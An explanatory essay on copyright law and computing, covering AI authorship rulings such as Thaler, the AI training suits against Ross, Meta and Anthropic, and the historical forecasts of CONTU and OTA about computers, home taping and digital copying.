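### What the courts and the Copyright Office decided

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to the Copyright Office to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his program, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author. The Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The court did not decide that argument, since he had waived it before the Office.

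The judges relied mainly on the wording of the Act. As Mondaq's *DC Circuit Holds That Human Authorship Is Required* explains, the Act defines a joint work by what its authors intend, and machines have no intentions. Wherever the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools. IPWatchdog's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Human Authorship Requirement in Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) reports that the judges also used CONTU's conclusion, along with the Office's human authorship rule, formally adopted in 1973, as evidence that the meaning of "author" was settled when Congress passed the 1976 Act.

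This was an odd use of the 1978 report. CONTU had based its statement that computers contribute no authorship partly on "society's experience with the computer", which is a claim about what the machines of the time could do, but the judges took the statement as evidence of what a word meant. They would probably have reached the same result without it, given the rest of the Act.

The Supreme Court ended the case on 2 March 2026 by declining, without comment, to hear it (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Court could still take up human authorship later (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works*).

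Few people want to name a machine as the author, so Thaler's case does not resolve most of MINSTREL's problem. The Copyright Office addressed the more common situation in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It had received more than 10,000 comments on AI. About half addressed whether generated works can have copyright, and the great majority of those commenters considered existing law adequate. The Office agreed that Congress need not act. It concluded that people keep copyright in what they create themselves, including human expression that remains visible in a generated image, but purely generated material has no copyright. It also found that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result, at least with "current generally available technology".

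Control was already the test in 1978, when CONTU recorded in a footnote that music examiners registered a computer-made composition only if the applicant had exercised "sufficient control" over its production. CONTU also advised Congress that it could wait to change the law, as the Copyright Office does now, and both based that advice on the technology of their time. But CONTU expected the person using the computer to be the author in any ordinary case, whereas the Office now holds that much valuable output has no author. CONTU was right that Congress could wait, and the courts have managed with the old statute for 47 years, but it did not foresee a large class of works that nobody owns.

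It is still unsettled how much human work is enough for copyright. In January 2025 the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had selected and replaced generated parts about 35 times. It had earlier refused to register Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he made using more than 600 Midjourney prompts and which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. Allen sued. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he argued that using AI is no different from using a camera, citing the Supreme Court's old ruling that a photographer can be an author.

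CONTU made the same comparison. In 1978 the commissioners believed that the Copyright Office followed their approach, but now Allen, the Office's opponent, relies on the camera. A photographer, though, chooses the subject, the light and the moment, and can usually foresee the picture. Someone who writes a prompt gets one of many pictures that would fit the words, and Allen's 600 prompts may mostly show that the first 599 did not produce what he wanted. But photographers also own their lucky shots. The court in Colorado had not ruled by July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the arguments.

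Courts abroad have faced the same problem under different laws. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected a picture made with the generator Stable Diffusion because the user had made aesthetic choices through his prompts and settings. In November 2026 a judge in Genoa ruled on Italian Brainrot, a cast of AI-generated meme creatures whose creators wanted to stop a line of trading cards. According to *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), the creators offered as evidence a ChatGPT session of six prompts written in 15 minutes, but the judge did not accept it as proof of authorship. *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l'AI* (Coraggio, 2026) concludes that creators must also be able to prove their authorship. American examiners had worried in 1965 about how to establish authorship.

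### The British rule of 1988

Britain received similar advice but legislated anyway. The Whitford Committee, which reviewed copyright for the government, reported in 1977 that a computer was a tool and needed no special rule. It thought the author was whoever had devised the instructions and supplied the data that produced the result. CONTU cited the committee in support, although the committee's definition could include the programmer, whom CONTU had left out. In a 1986 white paper, the government also saw no need for a provision, reasoning that if nobody had put in any skill or effort, there was nothing worth protecting.

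The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for the work's creation as its author. Copyright lasts for 50 years from the end of the year in which the work was made. Lord Young, the minister who introduced the bill, told the House of Lords in 1987 that he believed it was the first copyright law anywhere to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. Ireland, New Zealand, India and South Africa later adopted similar rules.

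In principle, this rule answers the question that OTA left open, because the *Etudes* always have an owner, but a court still has to decide who made the arrangements. The Programmer wrote MINSTREL and the Composer ran it, just as an AI company trains and operates a generator and a customer types the prompt. In the one reported English judgment to apply the rule, a 2006 case about a pool video game, the judge chose the programmer. He found that the player had contributed no artistic skill to the images on the screen. A customer who writes a long and careful prompt has a better claim than that player, but it is unclear how much better.

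The rule may also protect nothing. English courts now require an original work to be its author's own intellectual creation, and it is hard to see how a work with no human author could meet that standard. If it cannot, the rule has no effect, but if judges relax the standard for computers, a machine's work gets protection on easier terms than a person's.

Supporters of the rule say it gives investors certainty, but hardly anyone has relied on it in court, and two of the leading image generators, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E, were developed in the United States without it. The British government reviewed the rule in 2022 and kept it, having found no evidence that it did harm. In December 2024 the government consulted again and leaned towards repeal unless people could show that the rule did some good.

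## Did they foresee the dispute over copying works into computers?

To train a program to write text or make pictures, a company usually has to copy many existing works into a computer. The main copyright dispute over AI is now whether this copying needs the owners' permission. From 1963 to 1978, American lawyers and officials argued about an earlier version of this question. They debated whether copyright should apply at input, when a work was put into a machine, or at output, when the machine later printed or displayed something. For example, if a library stored an encyclopaedia on tape, the question was whether it owed the publisher anything before a reader asked to see an article.

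### The clause that the Register dropped

The Copyright Office's 1963 preliminary draft of a new law explicitly gave copyright owners the exclusive right to reproduce a work "in the programming or operation of an information storage and retrieval system", meaning a machine that held documents and found them on request.

The 1964 bill, printed in the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Copyright Law Revision, Part 5*, dropped the clause. It gave owners a general right to reproduce their works in copies and did not mention computers. At a meeting in New York that August, the lawyer Morton David Goldberg asked whether this right covered storage and retrieval devices. Kaminstein, the Register of Copyrights, replied that he knew of no harder or more important problem. His staff had deliberately left computers out because they expected many developments soon and thought courts could apply general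 wording to them. In 1965, as CONTU later recounted, Kaminstein added that an explicit rule might turn out to be "too broad or too narrow".

Kaminstein still thought that owners controlled input. He explained in 1965 that copying all or a substantial part of a work into a computer would reproduce it, whether the copy was on punched cards, on tape or in electronic storage. Printing out a whole work would reproduce it too. When the clause was dropped, owners lost a clear right over what the computer did with a work after input.

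Any of these copies could still be lawful as fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The 1964 bill would have required judges to weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Congress enacted nearly the same list in 1976, and judges now use it to decide the AI cases.

### The case for and against free input

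The House Judiciary Committee set out both sides of the dispute in March 1967. People who wanted to encourage computing said that putting a work into a computer did not in itself harm the copyright owner. They said the technology needed unlimited quantities of copyrighted material and asked for at least a partial exemption for input. They accepted that they should pay for output.

Publishers and authors replied that input was the only point at which they could control what a computer did with a work. They argued that a single electronic copy could replace many printed ones, and that if input were free, nobody would pay for machine-readable copies. They warned that computers could destroy their entire market, and that some could do so already. That last claim proved wrong, at least for the next decade. The argument about control was stronger, since a publisher had no way to count what people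 read on someone else's machine.

The committee mostly agreed with the owners. Storing a work, printing it out or displaying it to the public would need permission unless the use was fair. In 1966 it had suggested that entering key words or small excerpts might be fair. But the committee wrote that "mere scanning or manipulation" of a work inside the system was not covered by copyright law, because it made no copy. Someone who had lawfully bought a work on tape could therefore have a computer analyse it in any way.

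### Section 117 and the freeze

The House committee feared legislating too early in a field of "exploding technology". The Senate committee, besides wanting to avoid delay, wrote in October 1967 that nobody yet had enough information to settle the computer questions well. It also admitted that the Copyright Office and interested groups had not foreseen the impact of computers when they planned the revision.

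This was a little unfair to the drafters of 1963, but true of the earlier planning. Congress published 34 of the background studies that the Office began in 1955. One was on photocopying by libraries, but none were on computers. Kaminstein had similarly admitted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Supplementary Register's Report on the General Revision of the U.S. Copyright Law* (1965) that his 1961 recommendations were "not flexible and forward-looking enough".

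Section 117 of the 1976 Act carried out the postponement by giving copyright owners the same rights over computer uses as they had on 31 December 1977, the day before the new Act took effect. A judge in a case about computer use had to set aside the new Act's list of rights, decide whether the 1909 Act or state law applied, and work out what that older law meant for computers. The older law hardly mentioned them, and the Supreme Court's 1908 piano roll decision suggested that a tape no human could read was not a copy.

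Barbara Ringer, by then the Register of Copyrights, told a House hearing in 1974 that the freeze was "not very desirable as a legislative solution". She accepted it because a commission would report fairly soon, and because both sides had so far argued from "fears rather than facts".

The freeze under section 117 caused some harm. In 1979 a federal judge in Chicago heard a complaint that a rival had copied a chess program from a memory chip. He applied the old law because of section 117 and held that the chip was not a copy of the program. An appeals court upheld the result, but on the ground that the program had gone on sale without a copyright notice.

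### CONTU's advice on input and databases

CONTU said the main source of disagreement over works in computers was whether copyright should apply at input or at output, but found the question fairly easy to resolve. It considered storing a work in a computer's memory "merely one form of reproduction", which the new Act already covered. In its view, making only one copy or charging nothing for access was no excuse, just as it would not excuse a public library for duplicating whole books to lend out. The commissioners advised Congress to repeal section 117, and in December 1980 Congress replaced it with a rule about copying programs.

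The commissioners did allow for some copying into computers without the owner's permission. A scholar might store a work to prepare a concordance (an index of every word in it) or to analyse its grammar, since doing either by hand could take prohibitively long. But the scholar should erase the copy when the project ended, and would need the owner's permission to keep it.

The commissioners thought that copyright in a database protected its arrangement but not the individual facts. In their view, retrieving one address or chemical formula did not infringe copyright, but copying a substantial part of the database probably did. They relied partly on old cases about directories. The Supreme Court rejected the reasoning of two of those cases in its 1991 telephone directory ruling, and the commissioners' advice on databases has lasted less well than their advice on copying works into computers.

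### What counts as a copy when a model learns

The U.S. Copyright Office returned to the question of copying works into computers in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), which covers training generative AI. According to Manatt's *Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Report on Copyrighted Works in Generative AI Training*, the Office released this pre-publication version on 9 May 2025, less than 24 hours before the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, was dismissed. The table compares the report's analysis with the House committee's from 1967. In both, fair use can excuse a copy that would otherwise infringe.

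| Act | House committee, 1967 | Copyright Office, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing whole works in a computer | Infringes | Infringes, often several times over as developers download, convert and filter the files |
| Having the machine process stored works | Falls outside the law | May infringe, if the temporary copies last long enough |
| Producing a near-copy as output | Infringes | Probably infringes |
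| Copying a trained model | Not considered | Infringes only if the model has retained substantial protected expression |

Kaminstein and CONTU were clearly right about the first row. Most commenters to the Office, including some AI companies, accepted or did not dispute that gathering training data involves reproduction. They disagreed about whether that reproduction was fair use.

The second and fourth rows show what the old debate left out. Most of that debate concerned machines that stored a work in order to retrieve it later. Some AI products still work this way. The developer copies articles into a database, and the system fetches relevant passages when a user asks a question. Training is closer to the analysis that CONTU allowed scholars to do, except that it produces a machine that can generate new works rather than an index or a study of grammar. A model starts with random numbers,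 called weights. The developer feeds it examples, compares its output with them, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the next output is closer. The developer can then delete every example and keep the model with its adjusted weights.

Usually the weights capture general patterns, but a pattern can be so specific that it amounts to the text itself. Researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 on the linguist Noam Chomsky's famous sentence, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given the first word, the model assigned "green" a probability of 20 per cent, and each later word a probability of more than 90 per cent.

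How often models memorise the works they are trained on is disputed. One language model had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training data, which contained more than 200 million documents. But the advocacy group Public Knowledge pointed out that the image generator Stable Diffusion takes up about 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of its training set takes up around 80,000, so the model cannot contain most of the pictures. Finding out whether a model contains a copy of a particular work therefore means testing for that work, whereas a librarian in 1967 could have looked up which tapes were in the machine.

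### Does input alone do any harm?

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* was an unusually clean test of the claim that putting a work into a computer is harmless. Ross Intelligence, a small company, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from judges' opinions, which nobody owns. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, pairing legal questions with good and bad answers. Many of the questions were taken from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw database. Users of Ross's product saw none of the headnotes, but the trial judge found that Ross had infringed 2,243 of them.

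If American law had required payment only for output, as computer users proposed in 1967, Ross would have owed nothing, even though it advertised against Westlaw and took some of its customers. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair, because Ross used them for a very similar purpose in order to compete. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the rule against owning an idea that writers can express in only a few ways.

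The judges stressed that Ross's engine produced no new text, so the decision may not settle cases about chatbots. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for using their books to train Llama. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco found Meta's use "highly transformative", meaning it served a very different purpose from the books. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he held that the authors therefore had to win decisively on harm to the market for their books, and they had produced no evidence of any.

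Chhabria suggested that other authors might do better by arguing that AI can flood a market with competing books, even if none of them copies a particular author. The Office had recognized this kind of harm, called market dilution, a month before his ruling. Skadden's *Copyright Office Weighs In on AI Training and Fair Use* (2025) calls that a broad view, since courts usually count only sales lost to works that are the same or substantially similar. The publishers of 1967 feared that readers would use the electronic copy of a book instead of buying the printed one. They did not argue that computers could also take readers from authors by producing competing books.

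Authors now make almost the same argument that publishers made about a market for machine-readable copies, saying that training AI on their works without payment deprives them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected this as circular, since an owner loses a fee only if the law already required one, but the trial judge in *Ross* did count the loss of a possible market for training data.

### Pirated books

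The largest payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which was more about how Anthropic got its books than about training on them. Anthropic had bought and scanned printed books, but it had also downloaded millions from pirate websites. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that a judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, at about $3,000 a book for some 482,000 books.

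CONTU did not expect this. The commissioners wrote that the owner of a machine-readable work would "under any foreseeable circumstances, be able to control by contract" what happened to copies of it. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, and neither the pirate sites nor the companies that downloaded from them had signed one with the authors. The old belief that owners could control works at the point of input has a similar weakness. In the 1960s, putting a book into a computer usually meant paying someone to type it, so the publisher had some chance of hearing about it. Authors whose books Anthropic and Meta downloaded learned of it only later.

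CONTU's rule about erasing research copies has held up better. Alsup objected partly because Anthropic kept pirated books even after deciding not to train on them, and the settlement required it to destroy the files. But the law came to allow more than CONTU's rule did. In 2015 another appeals court let Google keep scans of millions of books, made without permission, so that people could search them. Google's project resembled CONTU's concordance, but it was commercial, permanent and far larger.

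### Sixty years of general wording

Kaminstein's general wording still works for several kinds of machine he could not have described. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". A clause from 1963 about storage and retrieval systems might well have been too broad for Google's index, and lawyers would probably still be arguing whether a language model is such a system.

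When a legislature leaves the question to courts, nobody knows the rule until judges have applied it. Companies had been training large models for years before the first rulings came in 2025. Other legislatures wrote rules in advance. Japan amended its law in 2018 to allow most copying for data analysis. The European Union did something similar in 2019, but let copyright owners opt out of commercial uses.

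In the United States the answer still depends on the case. The Office concluded that some training is probably transformative, but that commercial use of "vast troves" of works to make competing material, especially after illegal access, goes beyond fair use. Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that the Kadrey authors asked for permission to appeal in June 2026 and pointed out that judges had already disagreed. PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026) gives 3 May 2027 as the trial date in a related case brought by the publisher Entrepreneur Media.

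In 1967 the House committee hoped that copyright owners and computer users would work out a solution as they gained experience, perhaps through voluntary licences. The Copyright Office gave Congress much the same advice in 2025, when it saw no need yet for government to intervene and preferred to let the market for licences develop.

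## Did OTA foresee mass copying and altered images?

The table below scores all nine problems listed in the summary of OTA's 1986 study of intellectual property. A problem earns one point for each of the five tests it passes and half a point for each it partly passes. The scores are this reference's own, and another scorer could reasonably differ by a point on several of them.

The Office of Technology Assessment gave no dates for the separate problems, but it sorted most of them by urgency. In the summary, it called enforcement, private use, functional works and the international problem pressing, and derivative use, integrity and authorship "less ripe". In the study's final chapter, *Strategic Choices for Congress*, it put access to intangible works last. The table therefore uses urgency to judge timing. A pressing problem passes if it became costly between 1986 and about 1991, a less ripe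 one if it did so by about 2001, and a long-term one if it did so later.

| Problem | What OTA said | What happened | Score out of 5, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying authorship | Worldwide collaboration over networks could make a law based on authorship unworkable | Thousands of strangers wrote Linux from 1991 and Wikipedia from 2001, under standard licences. Image generators raised harder questions in 2022 | **2.** Problem partly, mechanism no, timing no, weight yes, action partly. Crowds caused little trouble, and OTA mainly proposed collecting data |
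| Detecting infringement | People could privately trade vast quantities of works | Napster, 1999 | **3½.** Problem yes, mechanism partly, timing partly, weight yes, action partly. Hobbyists already traded software, but music took 13 years |
| Private use | Nobody could enforce a ban on copying at home | Congress protected home taping of music in 1992. Film studios profited from the video recorder | **3½.** Problem yes, mechanism yes, timing no, weight partly, action yes. Home copying was already common |
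| Functional works | Software is writing that acts like a machine, and fits neither copyright nor patent law | Lawsuits over program design from the 1980s to 2021 | **4½.** Problem yes, mechanism yes, timing yes, weight partly, action yes. The industry grew without the new law OTA favoured |
| Derivative use | Owners and repackagers of information would dispute who may profit from new products | Rulings on music sampling and telephone directories in 1991, then suits over AI training | **4.** Problem yes, mechanism yes, timing yes, weight partly, action partly. OTA again proposed mainly research |
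| Intangible works | Owners could restrict access and charge for every use | Licensed e-books and streaming, mostly after 2007 | **3.** Problem yes, mechanism partly, timing yes, weight partly, action no. Subscriptions replaced most charges per use, and OTA postponed the issue |
| Educational goals | Developers would write for businesses, and schools would go without | Companies gave schools discounts and, from 2006, free online services. Costly journals did strain universities | **2.** Problem partly, mechanism no, timing no, weight partly, action yes. OTA suggested subsidies |
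| Integrity of works | People could distort an artist's work | Retouching software from 1990, and faked videos of real people from 2017 | **3.** Problem yes, mechanism partly, timing yes, weight no, action partly. OTA had the wrong victim in mind |
| International conflict | Foreigners would take satellite programmes unpaid, and poor countries would resist high prices | American trade threats from the late 1980s, and a world treaty in 1994 | **4.** Problem yes, mechanism partly, timing yes, weight yes, action partly. Copied discs mattered more than satellites |

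OTA scored 29½ out of 45. It earned 8 of 9 points for naming problems, but only 5 or 5½ on each of the other tests. Naming private use as a problem hardly counts as foresight, since 37 per cent of American homes already had a video recorder by the end of 1985.

The list of nine problems also omits companies that carry what other people upload, whose liability became one of the main copyright disputes of the internet. The summary does not mention the question, but the study's fourth chapter, *Impact of Technology on Enforcement of Intellectual Property Rights*, says nobody knew whether the operator of a computer bulletin board, a machine that hobbyists dialled to exchange messages and programs, was liable for what users posted.

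### Sharing an entire library

OTA wrote that individuals could "inexpensively and privately share the contents of an entire library". In its chapter on enforcement, it explained that copyright had always relied on owners to find infringers and sue them. That was practical while a pirate needed presses, paper, typesetters and customers, which were hard to hide. Computers let people copy cheaply and quickly at home. A digital copy was also as good as the original, so anyone who received one could supply the next person. OTA concluded that private lawsuits would become "largely ineffective" for controlling distribution.

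It expected the copies to travel over optical fibre and sit on optical discs. Laboratory fibre could already carry 100 novels nearly 100 miles in a second, according to the same chapter. (The summary gives 100 pages, which understates OTA's own evidence several hundredfold.)

OTA was right about the cost, speed and privacy, but it expected mass sharing to come with faster lines, and smaller files made it possible sooner. O'Scannlain (1999) explained in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* that the music on one compact disc would have filled hundreds of floppy discs, and that a single song took hours to download. The MP3 format made the files about twelve times smaller without much loss of quality, so people could swap songs years before most homes had fibre.

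Napster opened in June 1999. Its computers held only an index, and songs passed directly between users' machines. It attracted tens of millions of users before a court order led it to shut down in 2001. Gonzalez, in *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. v. Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc*, wrote that the new technologies had "blindsided" the major record labels. The labels had less excuse than most for being surprised, because the head of their trade association had reviewed chapters of OTA's study.

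OTA was cautious in judging how much harm copying did. In 1983 the economist Alan Greenspan, working for the record industry, told the Senate that home taping had cost the industry more than $1.4 billion in sales the year before. OTA called such figures inconclusive because it is usually impossible to tell whether a particular copy replaced a sale. The same problem arose with Napster. American revenue from recorded music fell by more than half between 1999 and 2014, and economists still disagree about how much of the fall file sharing caused.

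### Scenes that nobody filmed

OTA said a film-maker with a computer could create "scenes that were never actually filmed" or put existing images in new contexts. This was a modest step beyond existing practice. In 1982, *National Geographic* had digitally moved one of the pyramids at Giza to fit its cover. The tools were still expensive and scarce, but OTA expected them to become cheap. Adobe released the retouching program Photoshop in 1990, and in 1994 the film *Forrest Gump* showed its hero shaking hands with President Kennedy.

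The summary's example of misuse is an unscrupulous artist who distorts a famous work for profit without the original artist's knowledge. OTA thought that creators might come to value the integrity of their works as much as their income, and that copyright might have to protect both. Congress took small steps in this direction. In 1988, after directors protested against the colouring of black-and-white films, it required labels on altered versions of certain classics. The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 let painters, sculptors and some photographers object to the mutilation of their works, but it did not cover films.

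The people pictured have suffered the worst harm. In late 2017, a Reddit user began posting pornographic films to which he had added the faces of well-known actresses, and the word "deepfake" comes from his user name. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video meeting with faked colleagues.

Copyright does little for these victims. An actress usually owns no rights in the altered footage, and a company that loses money to a false video has no work to protect. Congress eventually used a different kind of law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including generated ones, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. A legislature that had followed OTA's example in 1986 would have strengthened artists' rights without protecting the people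 in the pictures.

### Access in place of ownership

OTA contrasted intangible works with printed books. An author could profit from a book only by selling copies, which buyers could then reread, lend or resell. Second-hand copies competed with the publisher's new ones and kept prices down. A copyright owner who delivers a work electronically doesn't have to part with a copy, and so can set the terms of every use. OTA feared that information would cost more and reach fewer people, contrary to the purpose of copyright.

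The prediction about control came true. In July 2009, Amazon discovered that a company without the rights had sold copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* for the Kindle. Amazon refunded the customers and deleted the books from their devices, which a bookseller could not have done with paperbacks. In 2018, a federal appeals court in New York held that people may not resell their music files through an online service, because moving a file makes a new copy. Since January 2025, California has required sellers to tell customers when they are buying only a licence.

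OTA's fear about cost mostly did not come true for listeners. A month's subscription to tens of millions of songs now costs less than many single albums did in the 1990s. The fear came closer to coming true for libraries. In 2011, the publisher HarperCollins began making library e-books expire after 26 loans, so libraries had to keep rebuying popular titles.

OTA advised Congress that access might not warrant legislation yet because the problem was still small, but added that it was cumulative and could become much more serious once intangible works were the norm. This was a reasonable judgement in 1986, but it gave lawmakers nothing to do until owners and customers had both grown used to the new terms.

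### OTA's study of home taping

In 1986, Japanese and European manufacturers announced that they would sell digital audio tape recorders in the United States. These could make copy after copy with almost no loss of quality, and the record companies asked Congress for protection. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote *Copyright and Home Copying* (1989) in response to the committees that had to decide whether to grant it.

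OTA commissioned its own survey because companies with a stake in the results had paid for most earlier ones and had not fully published their methods. In autumn 1988, interviewers questioned about 1,500 people aged ten or over. Four in ten had taped recorded music in the past year. Most of those who copied a record, tape or disc owned the original, and they often made the copy to play in a car or a portable player. Respondents thought it acceptable to copy music for themselves or a friend, but not to sell the copies. They strongly opposed every fee or technical restriction in the survey, although OTA had reported in 1986 that many people would accept a royalty on blank tapes.

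Fred Mannering, an OTA contractor, used the survey to estimate what would happen if the government could ban home taping. His estimates of the extra revenue for record companies varied by a factor of 30, depending on the assumptions. In every estimate, consumers lost more than the companies gained, and in the short term society as a whole lost billions of dollars. He could not say whether a ban would benefit society in the long term by encouraging more new music.

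These findings reflected how people shared music in 1988. Of the 261 people who borrowed recordings from outside their household, about three-quarters borrowed from three people or fewer, and only 16 of all respondents belonged to a club for swapping music. Napster later let a listener get recordings from millions of strangers. OTA originally planned to ask about copying on computers too, according to *Music enthusiast or lawbreaker?* in Quirk's, but its survey dealt with audio and video taping.

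OTA showed more foresight in the report's policy chapter than in its survey. It told Congress that digital technology was eroding the boundaries between audio, video and software, and between tapes and computer discs. It said a law written for one industry or machine would be easier to draft, but its usefulness "may be shorter-lived". OTA's options ranged from doing nothing to requiring copy protection in recorders, and it noted that a narrow law could serve as a stopgap while Congress worked on a broad one.

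### Why the 1992 Act missed the computer

Congress chose a narrow law. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was a bargain with three main parts:

- Digital audio recorders had to include a system that lets people copy an original but marks each copy, so that another such recorder will refuse to copy it again.
- Manufacturers and importers had to pay a royalty on these recorders and on blank digital tapes and discs, for record companies, performers, songwriters and music publishers to share.
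- Copyright owners could no longer sue people for taping music at home for their own use.

The Act's definitions excluded ordinary computers. They covered only machines whose recording function was designed or marketed mainly for copying music, and a computer's hard drive has many other uses. The music also had to be copied from an object that contained only sounds and material incidental to them, such as a compact disc, or from a transmission of one. Copies made from a hard drive did not qualify, because a hard drive also contains programs.

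The record industry tested this wording in court when Diamond Multimedia began to sell the Rio, a pocket player that took MP3 files from a computer. A trial judge thought that exempting hard drives would "eviscerate" the Act, since anyone could escape it by passing music through a computer. On appeal in June 1999, the month Napster opened, O'Scannlain agreed that this might be true but said Congress seemed to have created the loophole on purpose. The Senate committee had written that the Act would not cover a typical personal computer, even if it could copy music. Congress therefore chose the exemption, and its choice was understandable because few people kept music on computers in 1992, and a royalty on every machine would have made offices pay for copying they did not do.

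In 1986, six years before the Act, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) warned of a similar problem. It wrote that a royalty on blank tapes might work for a while, but that extending it to works delivered online could prove so difficult as to "negate the solution itself". OTA expected the difficulty to be in collecting and distributing the money, but in fact no royalty was ever due on computers.

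The loophole also hurt computer users. The Act protected people who copied songs onto cassettes for personal use. Napster argued that its customers had the same protection, but the appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover downloading to a hard drive. From 2003 to 2008, the record industry sued or threatened to sue some 35,000 people for sharing music.

The courts have since kept to the narrow reading. In 2014, an alliance of artists and record companies sued General Motors over cars that copied compact discs to a built-in hard drive. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the alliance (Edwards, 2020). DisCo's *The D.C. Circuit Rejects Sweeping Interpretation of Audio Home Recording Act*, on the blog of a computer industry group that supported the defence, points out that the alliance's reading could have covered laptops and smartphones.

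### The 1998 Act and OTA's ten-year forecast

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of October 1998 was much broader. It banned breaking the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, and selling tools for doing so. It also largely settled the question about bulletin boards by protecting online companies from damages for infringing copies their users posted, if the companies met certain conditions and removed the copies when an owner complained.

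OTA had foreseen arguments for and against the law on digital locks. It wrote that electronic systems could let owners control and monitor access, and that the government might help by setting industry standards. But it added that policymakers might have to weigh this control against the drawbacks of restricting public access and monitoring what private citizens read. Congress gave owners legal support and addressed the drawbacks partly through a review every three years, in which the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses. Exemptions have allowed people to unlock mobile phones and repair tractors. Unlike the monitoring that CONTU proposed, this review has a timetable and a named official.

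Neither part of the Act stopped Napster, which launched eight months later. Compact discs had no copy protection to break, and removing a file on request works best when the file is on a company's own computer.

The one dated forecast in OTA's foreword was that even if Congress acted in 1986, it would need to be prepared to "act again within the next decade". The forecast was correct, even without the 1998 Act, which came two and a half years too late to count. Before the decade ended in April 1996, Congress had restricted software rental and protected visual artists in 1990, passed the home recording law in 1992, and given record companies a right over digital transmissions in 1995.

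The forecast was also easy. By OTA's own list, Congress had changed copyright law to deal with technology in 1972, 1976, 1980 and 1984, so anyone who expected that pace to continue would have predicted another change by 1996. OTA's warning that the next law would soon go out of date as well was more useful. That law was passed in 1992, and seven years later a pocket music player showed that the warning was right.

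### Software as a literary work

CONTU had advised Congress to protect computer programs by copyright, as it did books. Congress did so in a 1980 amendment, which defined a program as a set of instructions for a computer. The amendment also let the owner of a copy make any copies or changes needed to run the program, and keep a backup.

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea or any process that carries it out. The commissioners knew that expression is hard to separate from either in a program, and they thought it would be "futile" to draw the line in 1978. They expected most infringers to copy programs outright, at least for the time being, and left other cases to the courts.

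In *Dissent of Commissioner Hersey* (1978), John Hersey argued that the commission should at once draw a line between a programmer's written plans, which he accepted could be copyrighted, and the finished program, which he considered part of a machine. He compared the program to a cam, the shaped piece of metal that makes a drill advance, pause and retract. Someone once wrote those movements down as instructions, but nobody calls the cam a literary work. He also doubted that programmers needed the protection. They wrote around a million programs a year, but had registered only 1,205 between 1964 and the start of 1977, and IBM and Burroughs accounted for 971 of them. The commission had not heard of any theft that other laws could not deal with.

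His predictions have a mixed record. He said that companies would claim copyright while also keeping their programs secret, and most commercial software still reaches customers in a form that people cannot easily read. He did not foresee the free software movement, which has used copyright to require openness since the 1980s. He thought large computer makers would gain at the expense of small independent firms, but in the 1980s independents such as Microsoft and Lotus flourished while IBM lost ground. His evidence about theft came from a time when machines were expensive and customers were few. Once millions of people owned personal computers, they could copy a program in a few minutes with a cheap disc, much as the majority had expected.

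Hersey was right that the line between writing and machinery would cause trouble. OTA agreed with him in 1986 and suggested a separate body of law for "works of function". It thought such works would soon need clearer rules if they were to be developed and widely used. This was a false alarm, since programs came into wide use under the old rules, and Mostly IP History judged in 2019 that the software sector had "prospered with copyright protection".

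The Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious by 1992, when it published *Finding a Balance*. It reported that most legal experts and companies preferred existing law, because a special law for software might soon be obsolete and would not be covered by the treaties that protect copyright abroad. But it questioned whether courts could keep stretching copyright to fit software "indefinitely", perhaps to the detriment of other kinds of work.

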